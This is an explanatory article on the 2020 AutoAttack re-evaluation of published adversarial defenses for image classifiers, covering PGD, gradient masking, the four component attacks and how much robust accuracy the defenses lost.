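# The 2020 AutoAttack re-evaluation of published adversarial defenses

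## What were adversarial defenses claiming, and why were the claims doubted by 2020?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as cat, truck or the digit 7. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Many papers have proposed defenses, which are changes to a classifier or its training meant to make it harder to fool, and they usually report a figure for how well the defended classifier resists such changes to pictures. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) checked those figures for more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers by running one fixed set of four attacks, which they named AutoAttack. Nearly every classifier did worse than its own paper had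 reported, which few people who had followed the field since 2016 would have found very surprising.

### What goes into a robustness claim

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing, and they found a barely visible one for every image on every network they studied. In one example, the network had recognized a set of photographs correctly but labeled every altered copy "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or training data, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained model.

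"Barely visible" is too vague to test, so papers set a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change an attack may make. Digital images commonly store each color value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, which classifier code rescales to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This budget uses the l-infinity or maximum norm, which measures the largest change to any single value and does not limit how many values change. Some papers instead use the l2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable.

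*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple arithmetic argument for why a 3% change would be enough. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by εmn. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values, so changing each value by 8/255 can move the score by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

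A claim of robustness also has to include an assumption about what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Nearly all the defenses relevant here were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, which is harder to achieve.

The headline figure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. For example, a classifier that labels 85 of 100 test images correctly without interference has a clean accuracy of 85%. If an attack finds a change within the budget that causes an error on 35 of those 85, robust accuracy is 50%, because the 15 images the classifier originally got wrong also count as failures. A better attack with the same budget might fool it on ten more, lowering robust accuracy to 40% even though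 the classifier hasn't changed. The figure therefore depends on both the model and the attack, which is easy to forget when a results table lists only the model's name beside it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a properly stated claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access and a maximum-norm budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255). Actual claims on CIFAR-10 at that budget reached 80%, whereas an undefended network scores about zero.

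### PGD and adversarial training

Most of these figures came from one attack, projected gradient descent or PGD. It needs a number to push on. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, written z. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct class y:

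$$L = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. With ten classes, any loss above that means some wrong class has a higher probability than the right one, so an attacker who can raise the loss that far is certain to cause an error.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD in the maximum norm repeats a single update:

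$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, and the step size η sets how far to move. The projection P_S moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, if a step takes our red value of 120 up to 131, the projection returns it to 128. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. The search starts from the original image or a random point within the budget, and the attacker can restart it from any number of random points. Whoever runs the attack has to choose the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and those choices turned out to matter a great deal.

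The best-known defense, adversarial training, uses the same methods. The developer attacks the network throughout training and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a fast attack that takes one big step in the gradient's direction. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can also do well in such training by weakening the attack instead of learning to resist it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) includes experiments in which networks trained against one-step attacks had learned to make those attacks produce weak examples, which even undefended models could classify.

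Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many-step PGD in training instead. Training then becomes a min-max problem of finding the network weights that minimize the loss when an attacker maximizes it within the budget. They reported a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, published their code and challenged others to break the models. They also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, because 100,000 random restarts on a given image all ended at about the same loss. That was fair evidence for the networks and the few images they tested, but other authors then relied on PGD for networks built quite differently, where nobody had checked that the conjecture held.

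### How earlier defenses fell

PGD works only if the gradient points in a useful direction. Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless or misleading to an attacker without making the model robust. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker can't find them in the usual way. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which got past masking by training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting adversarial examples against the real target.

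Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. It had seemed strong because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote new attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images. Several of the old attacks had failed because the gradients had become so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

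Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. One detector added an extra class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier. It caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made to fool the original, unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the protected network instead, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. An attack designed for a particular defense, with full knowledge of how it works, is called an adaptive attack. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against such attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

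Researchers proposing new defenses took some of this into account, and by 2018 they were claiming robustness to strong white-box attacks. Athalye and two colleagues examined nine such defenses accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), excluding those with mathematical proofs of robustness. Seven of the nine depended on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

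Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses later broken, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the row changes in jumps, an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. Its inventors built a special attack to cope with this, trained against it, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. In their own results, however, adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with no access to the model should never beat one with full access. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% under their attacks, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

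Another of the nine defenses resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The paper proposing it had dismissed an attack that accounted for many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by averaging gradients over them, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Unlike these breaks, which took some ingenuity, the next one mostly took patience. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version. They reported that this raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also proposed two variants that take less computation and need no attacked images during training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*,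 retrained these variants because the original models were not public, then attacked them with ordinary PGD at different settings. The results below are for 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 76.5 out of 255.

| Model | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
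| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The left column shows results for PGD at its usual settings for this dataset. Only the step size, number of steps and number of restarts change across a row, yet logit squeezing drops from 70.6% to 5.0%, while adversarial training loses only 7 points. Full adversarial logit pairing also held up on MNIST, at 85.7% to 89.9% depending on how Mosbach and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. The idea therefore had some value, but far less than the original figures had suggested.

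### The 2019 guidelines, and what they left to the author

Several researchers who had been breaking defenses then worked with others on guidelines for testing them, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They asked authors to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to assume that the attacker knows the defense, and to release code and trained models. Above all, they asked authors to attack their own defense adaptively, trying as hard as they could to prove it useless, and not to rely on running existing attacks at default settings.

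They added a long checklist of sanity tests, many of which would have caught the failures above. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the original attack had not finished. Allowing larger perturbations should always help the attacker, and allowing large enough ones should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Attacks that use no gradients should do worse than attacks that do; if they do better, the model is probably masking its gradients. They included each test because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed. They called the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned readers against following it mindlessly.

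The advice had an effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reported that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They then took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of them tested adaptively by their own authors, and broke every one without needing new techniques. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so this is not a failure rate for the whole field. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an older defense without rethinking it for the new one.

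Croce and Hein also found in their own experiments that papers that tried to follow the guidelines could still get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of any test that worked without being retuned for each defense. The person who tuned the attack was also the person who had invented the defense and hoped to publish it, which could cause errors even if nobody cheated. Most bugs in a classifier make its results look worse, so its author looks for them, but a bug in the attack or a badly chosen step size makes the defense look better, and the author can mistake that for success. Carlini and colleagues had warned of this, but even after the warning, the author was still the only judge of whether the attack was good enough.

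It also made papers hard to compare. If one paper reports 55% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and another reports 47% under 1,000 steps with many restarts, readers can't tell which model is more robust.

Croce and Hein proposed running the same attacks, with the same settings, on every model, so that researchers no longer chose how their own defenses were tested. Tramèr and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the thirteen defenses they studied. They wrote that no single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test that any new defense should have to pass, and did not claim that it automated adaptive attacks.

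## How does the fixed set of four attacks work?

AutoAttack runs four attacks on the test images. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and they differ in the loss they try to raise. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps the ones that help. If any of the four finds an adversarial example within the budget, AutoAttack counts the image as a failure for the classifier. Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD and one of its losses in the 2020 paper. They took FAB and Square Attack from earlier papers they had written or co-written.

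### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD usually keeps the same step size throughout. Large steps raise the loss quickly but keep overshooting the best points, while small steps may not reach them before the iterations run out. PGD also ignores how many iterations remain and whether the loss is still rising. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls.

The first step size is 2ε, which is enough to carry a color value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. With a budget of 8/255, the red value of 120 from the earlier example can jump from 112 straight to 128. After the first step, each iteration finds the point z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ where an ordinary PGD step would land, and mixes that step with the previous movement:

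$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

The last term is called momentum. Suppose the red value starts at 120 and the first step raises it to its limit of 128. If the gradient then reverses, plain PGD with a step of 16 would lower it to 112. APGD goes three quarters of that distance (down 12) and adds a quarter of the previous movement (up 2), so the value lands on 118. This reduces the swings while the steps are large.

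APGD reconsiders the step size only at certain checkpoints. With N iterations, checkpoint j comes at iteration p_j N, rounded up, where

$$p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06\}$$

The first stretch takes up 22% of the iterations. Each later stretch is shorter by 3% of the total, but never below 6%. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

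1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The table below shows the schedule for 100 iterations at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the smallest step size APGD could have reached by that point, in units of 1/255.

| Checkpoint (iteration) | Steps since the last one | Steps that must raise the loss to pass condition 1 | Step size if halved every time |
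|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 1/16 |

The second condition detects an attack that cycles without making progress. Suppose the loss rises slightly for three steps, falls back to where it started on the fourth, and repeats this pattern. Between iterations 41 and 57, 12 of the 16 steps would be successful, which is just enough to pass the first condition even though the loss has not increased overall.

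Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps search only nearby images, so it makes sense to start them from the best one found.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at each of three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε). They used 43 models trained for robustness in the maximum norm and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. The comparison favored PGD, because they picked the best of the six separately for each model after seeing the results.

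APGD was slightly stronger than PGD, leaving an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that performed best most often. The bigger benefit is that nobody has to find the right step size, which varies a lot between models. The table shows robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 models, named after the people who proposed them, under cross-entropy attacks at 8/255. The PGD columns are for the version without momentum.

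| Model | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

A step of 2ε works worst against the model by Shafahi and colleagues and by far the best against the one by Mustafa and colleagues. APGD does about as well as the best step size, or better, on both, but falls almost 5 points short of it on Zhang and Wang's model. APGD mostly lost on models like this one, where the 2ε step worked best. Croce and Hein think that the gradients on these models are misleading and that PGD with huge steps therefore works as a kind of informed random search.

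Running ordinary PGD for more iterations doesn't fix the problem either. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes on well-known robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the loss tended to level off early. APGD reached a higher loss at every budget they tried, from 25 iterations to 1,000. Its checkpoints are further apart when it has more iterations, so a longer run explores for longer before it narrows its search.

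### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The first APGD attack in AutoAttack uses the cross-entropy loss. That loss has a known weakness, which is that its gradient can round to zero when the logits are very large. The second APGD attack therefore uses a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - r}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, r is the highest logit among the other classes, and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are all the logits from highest to lowest. For example, a picture of a cat might have logits of 8 for cat, 6 for dog, 3 for truck and less for every other class. The top of the fraction is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, 8 − 6 = 2. The bottom is the highest logit minus the third highest, 8 − 3 = 5. The loss is therefore −2/5 = −0.4. It rises toward zero as the gap between cat and dog shrinks, and it becomes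 positive only when another class has the highest logit.

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 turns the fraction into 2,000 over 5,000, which has the same value. Adding 100 to every logit also leaves the fraction unchanged, because its numerator and denominator are both differences. Neither operation changes the label the classifier gives, so it's reasonable that neither should affect the attack.

The formula divides by the gap between first and third place because, if it used the gap between first and second, the top and bottom would be equal for every correctly classified image. The loss would then be −1 everywhere, with no slope for the attack to follow. As a side effect of using third place, the attack can also raise the loss by lowering the truck score. If truck falls from 3 to 1, the loss rises from −0.4 to about −0.29, even though the dog score is no closer to the cat score.

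Averaged over the 43 models, APGD left a robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the improvement from PGD to APGD. But the average is a bit misleading, because more than a third of the difference comes from one model with very large logits, which kept 85.58% under cross-entropy and less than 1% under DLR. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy was the better loss, leaving 44.56% compared with 46.03% for DLR.

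An older loss from Carlini and Wagner uses the same gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, but doesn't divide it. On average it came within a point of DLR, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better, so Croce and Hein preferred DLR as the safer choice.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to push the image toward one particular wrong class t:

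$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

The top of the fraction is now the correct class's logit minus the target's. The bottom also had to change, because the old version would again equal the top if the target ranked third. Replacing the third logit with the average of the third and fourth avoids this. In the cat example, the bottom is 8 − (3 + 1)/2 = 6, so the loss is about −0.33 when the target is dog and −0.83 when it is truck.

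The attack runs once for each of nine targets, the wrong classes that score highest on the original image. These include every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only a small fraction of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the target.

Targeting helped in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The largest improvement was from 48.41% to 35.93%, while the improvement on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was from 46.03% to 44.28%. The comparison was slightly uneven because the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five. On MNIST, targeting mostly made the attack weaker, but Croce and Hein accepted this because Square Attack does better there.

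The first release did not include the targeted versions. The software's change log, copied on Ecosyste.ms, dates the switch to August 2020 and lists speed, accuracy and datasets with many classes as the reasons. The introduction to the 2020 paper still mentions five restarts for each gradient-based attack, probably left over from the earlier version.

### FAB

PGD searches for any error within a fixed budget ε. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) instead searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, regardless of the budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which uses the same idea as an older attack called DeepFool. DeepFool stops at the first error it finds, while FAB keeps looking for one closer to the original image. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. One run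 of FAB can therefore estimate robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each.

The boundary between the correct class y and a target class t is the surface where their logits are equal. FAB treats this surface as flat near the current image, which makes the distance to it easy to calculate. In the maximum norm the distance is

$$d = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \rVert_1}$$

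The denominator of this fraction is the sum of how strongly each color value affects the gap between the two logits. Suppose the gap is 2 and the sum is 100. Changing every value by d in the most useful direction closes the gap by 100d, so a change of 0.02, or about 5/255, should be enough to reach the boundary. As with DLR, multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the result, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000.

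FAB moves the image to the flat boundary by the shortest route that keeps every color value between 0 and 1. Real boundaries are curved, so the image usually ends up slightly off, and FAB recalculates and moves it again. Repeated moves can take the image far from the original, so FAB also finds the point on the flat boundary closest to the original and shifts the next position toward that point. This shift has a weight of at most 10% in the settings used for MNIST and CIFAR-10. FAB also overshoots by about 5% to help the image cross the real boundary.

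When the classifier makes a mistake, FAB saves the altered image, moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and continues. For example, the first error might be at a distance of 10/255, outside a budget of 8/255. Moving back puts the image at 9/255, probably still near the boundary. The next crossing might be at 8.5/255, and the one after that at 7.8/255, inside the budget. After the last iteration, FAB reduces the change a little further with three quick steps of interpolation between the best altered image and the original.

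The original FAB calculates a gradient for every class at every step to find the nearest boundary, which takes a great deal of computation with 1,000 classes. The targeted version in AutoAttack considers only the boundary with one target class at a time and uses the same nine targets as APGD.

In the FAB paper's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB was much stronger than PGD in the l2 norm, reducing average robust accuracy to 35.57%, compared with 44.94% for PGD. In the maximum norm, which most of the defenses in the 2020 study used, the two were nearly equal (45.47% for FAB and 46.07% for PGD), and on a reduced version of ImageNet PGD was slightly stronger. So AutoAttack includes FAB less for its average strength than for its different method, which may succeed where APGD gets stuck.

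### Square Attack

APGD and FAB follow gradients, so gradient masking could stop both. Square Attack uses no gradients. It is a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's score for each class, as Andriushchenko, Croce and two colleagues explained in *Square Attack* (2019).

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts the colors underneath it up or down at random by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and a random direction for each of the three colors, shifts every value in the square by 2ε in that direction, and cuts off whatever exceeds the budget. Since every value is already at one edge of its allowed range, this either flips it to the other edge or leaves it where it was. With ε = 8, a red value that was originally 120 is always at 112 or 128.

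The attack then queries the classifier for new scores. If the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score has shrunk, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change. It stops when the predicted label changes or it reaches its query limit.

Squares work well because most image classifiers start by passing small square filters over the picture, and a solid block of changed color affects many filter outputs at once. The first squares cover 80% of the image, or about 29 by 29 pixels on CIFAR-10, and later squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack follows a schedule written for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so it never reaches the smallest squares.

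Random search is usually less efficient than following a good gradient. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, Square Attack left 53.10% robust accuracy, while targeted APGD left 44.28%. But on their MNIST model, Square Attack was stronger, leaving 88.56% compared with 90.57% for targeted APGD. It was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in the study.

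### Combining the four results

These settings are for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image. Croce and Hein used a modified version for randomized models. The last column counts passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes a gradient. APGD needs one of each per iteration, while FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

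| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly and all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein call this a worst-case evaluation. The test is fair because one successful change within the budget proves that the image is vulnerable, whichever attack found it.

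As a result, the combined score can be lower than the score from any single attack. Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly and the attacks do the following:

| Image | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
| 2 | correct | fooled | fooled | correct | fooled |
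| 3 | correct | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

No single attack lowers robust accuracy below 60%, but only image 5 is still classified correctly under all four, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%. The combined score can never be higher than the lowest individual score, and it would have equaled that score if the attacks had all fooled the same images.

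In practice, the four attacks mostly succeed on the same images, so running all four rarely uncovers many more failures than running the best one. For 44 of the 49 deterministic models in the study, the combined score was within one percentage point of the best single attack. The largest gap was 2.17 points, on a model that still classified 29.10% of images correctly under FAB alone and 26.93% under all four attacks.

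The main reason to run four attacks is that any one of them can fail badly, and it's hard to know in advance which one. APGD with cross-entropy left one model with 89.48% robust accuracy when another attack reduced it to zero. FAB left a different model at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Croce and Hein put Square Attack's worst shortfall at 70 points, but their appendix includes a worse case, where it left 88.55% robust accuracy and targeted APGD left 0.01%. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack.

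Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, describe the usual procedure, in which the software runs the attacks in the order of the table and gives each attack only the images on which all the earlier ones failed. This produces the same combined score as running every attack on every image, with less computation. Robust models take longer to test because more of their images go through all four attacks, which takes about 9,700 network passes per image.

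### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call the attacks parameter-free in the title of their 2020 paper because they fixed the attacks' settings once and used them for every dataset, model and norm. For APGD, these settings include the initial step of 2ε, the momentum weight, the 75% threshold and the checkpoint formula. FAB always retreats a tenth of the distance after each success, and Square Attack always starts at a size of 80%. The limits of 100 iterations, nine targets and 5,000 queries are also fixed. To test a new deterministic defense, a person supplies only the model, the test images, the norm and ε.

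Croce and Hein did, however, choose the targeted versions after comparing them with the untargeted ones on largely the same models that they went on to evaluate. The drops in robust accuracy are still valid, since every adversarial example is a real error within the budget. But the settings may suit those models a little better than they suit later defenses.

### How much each attack contributes

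Melis and colleagues tested how much each attack adds by running the sequence on four CIFAR-10 models and switching the attacks on one at a time. Three of the models were adversarially trained and had well-established robustness. The fourth used k-winners-take-all, a defense known to mask gradients. The table shows the attack success rate on 1,000 images at a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. A higher rate means a stronger attack.

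| Attacks used | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + APGD with targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the three robust models, the two APGD attacks accounted for almost all of the set's success. FAB added 0.1 points on one of them, or one image out of 1,000. Square Attack added nothing on these models, but it added almost 11 points on the model that masks its gradients. Melis and colleagues also tried random starting points and averaging gradients over several passes, which usually changed the results on the robust models by 0.1 points or less.

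FAB and Square Attack, which added so little, also took the most computation. On the WideResNet, the two APGD attacks used an average of 1,440 network passes per image and took 556 seconds in total. Adding the other two raised this to 6,683 passes and 2,449 seconds. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and saving the full set for models suspected of masking their gradients.

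Targeted APGD may be slower than it needs to be. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tested it on a robust CIFAR-10 model, where it took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29% robust accuracy. Untargeted APGD with DLR took 276 seconds and left 68.23%. They then built a hybrid that starts with cross-entropy, spends a few steps pushing the image away from its tenth-ranked class, and continues with untargeted DLR. The hybrid took 275 seconds and left 67.44%. Across twelve robust models, it was at most 0.7 points weaker than targeted APGD, and on eleven of them the difference was less than 0.2 points.

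The table makes the case for dropping FAB and Square Attack look stronger than it is. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so a contribution of zero means that FAB was redundant, not that it was weak. In the 2020 study, FAB alone came within a point of targeted APGD on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, so it would probably have looked far more useful if it had gone first.

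Melis and colleagues also tested only four models on one dataset, a limitation they acknowledge. MNIST would have given a different result. On one adversarially trained MNIST model in the 2020 study, accuracy was 94.05% under APGD with cross-entropy and 93.56% under APGD with targeted DLR, but 88.00% under Square Attack. Leaving out Square Attack could have overstated that model's robustness by more than 5 percentage points.

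Their advice also requires somebody, often the author of the defense, to judge beforehand whether a model is likely to be masking its gradients.

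## Which defenses were tested, and which lost the most?

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, 43 built to resist changes measured in the maximum norm and six built to resist changes measured in the l2 norm. They also ran nine evaluations of randomized models. The defenses came from 35 sources, mostly papers from the leading machine learning and computer vision conferences of 2019 and 2020. One source was a software library on GitHub, and two were papers that ICLR had rejected.

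The table below groups the deterministic models. A drop is the robust accuracy the original paper reported minus the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Models | Range of drops | Drops above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | maximum | 8/255 or 0.031 | 28 | −0.03 to 39.97 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum | 4/255 or 0.02 | 3 | about 1.5 to 32.98 | 2 |
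| CIFAR-100 | maximum | 8/255 | 2 | 5.08 to 9.15 | 0 |
| MNIST | maximum | 0.3 | 9 | 1.05 to 64.25 | 1 |
| ImageNet | maximum | 4/255 | 1 | 5.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.09 to 3.92 | 0 |
| ImageNet | l2 | 3 | 1 | 6.79 | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 drops above 10 points are on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm. The nine models in the CIFAR-100, ImageNet and l2 rows come from only six sources. Four of those sources also supplied CIFAR-10 models for the maximum norm, each of which lost less than 6 points. These rows therefore mostly contain defenses that held up fairly well everywhere, so their fewer large drops don't show that authors evaluate defenses better on other datasets or in the l2 norm.

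The share of models that lost more than 10 points also depends on the version of the study. Croce and Hein released the first version in March 2020. It covered 33 deterministic models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 of them lost more than 10 points. The final version still included those 13, but it added 16 models that each lost at most 9.15 points, which lowered the share from 39% to 27%.

### Where the models came from

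Most of the models were publicly available. Mao and colleagues and Augustin and colleagues each sent one deterministic model privately, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues sent two. When Croce and Hein could not get a trained network, they trained one using the original authors' released code. They did this for three deterministic models, from papers by Taghanaki and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues.

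Several other authors did not reply to requests or could not provide a model or even code. The paper does not name them, so readers cannot look up what they had claimed for their defenses. I suspect that people who share their models are, if anything, more confident in them, which would mean the missing defenses were no better than the tested ones, but the study cannot confirm this.

The sample is therefore not random, so 13 in 49 is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail.

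### How comparable the reported figures are

Croce and Hein attacked each model with the same budget as its original paper. They used the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. The original papers were less consistent in how they measured robustness, so some of the differences between their figures and Croce and Hein's are not due to the strength of the attack.

Some papers had used only part of the test set, so a drop of 2 or 3 points for a single model might be due to chance. For example, a robust accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images could easily be 3 points above or below the figure for the full set. But chance would raise about as many figures as it lowered, and 48 of the 49 models came out lower than reported. The two ImageNet drops have a similar margin of error because AutoAttack used a smaller sample there, and both are about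 twice that margin.

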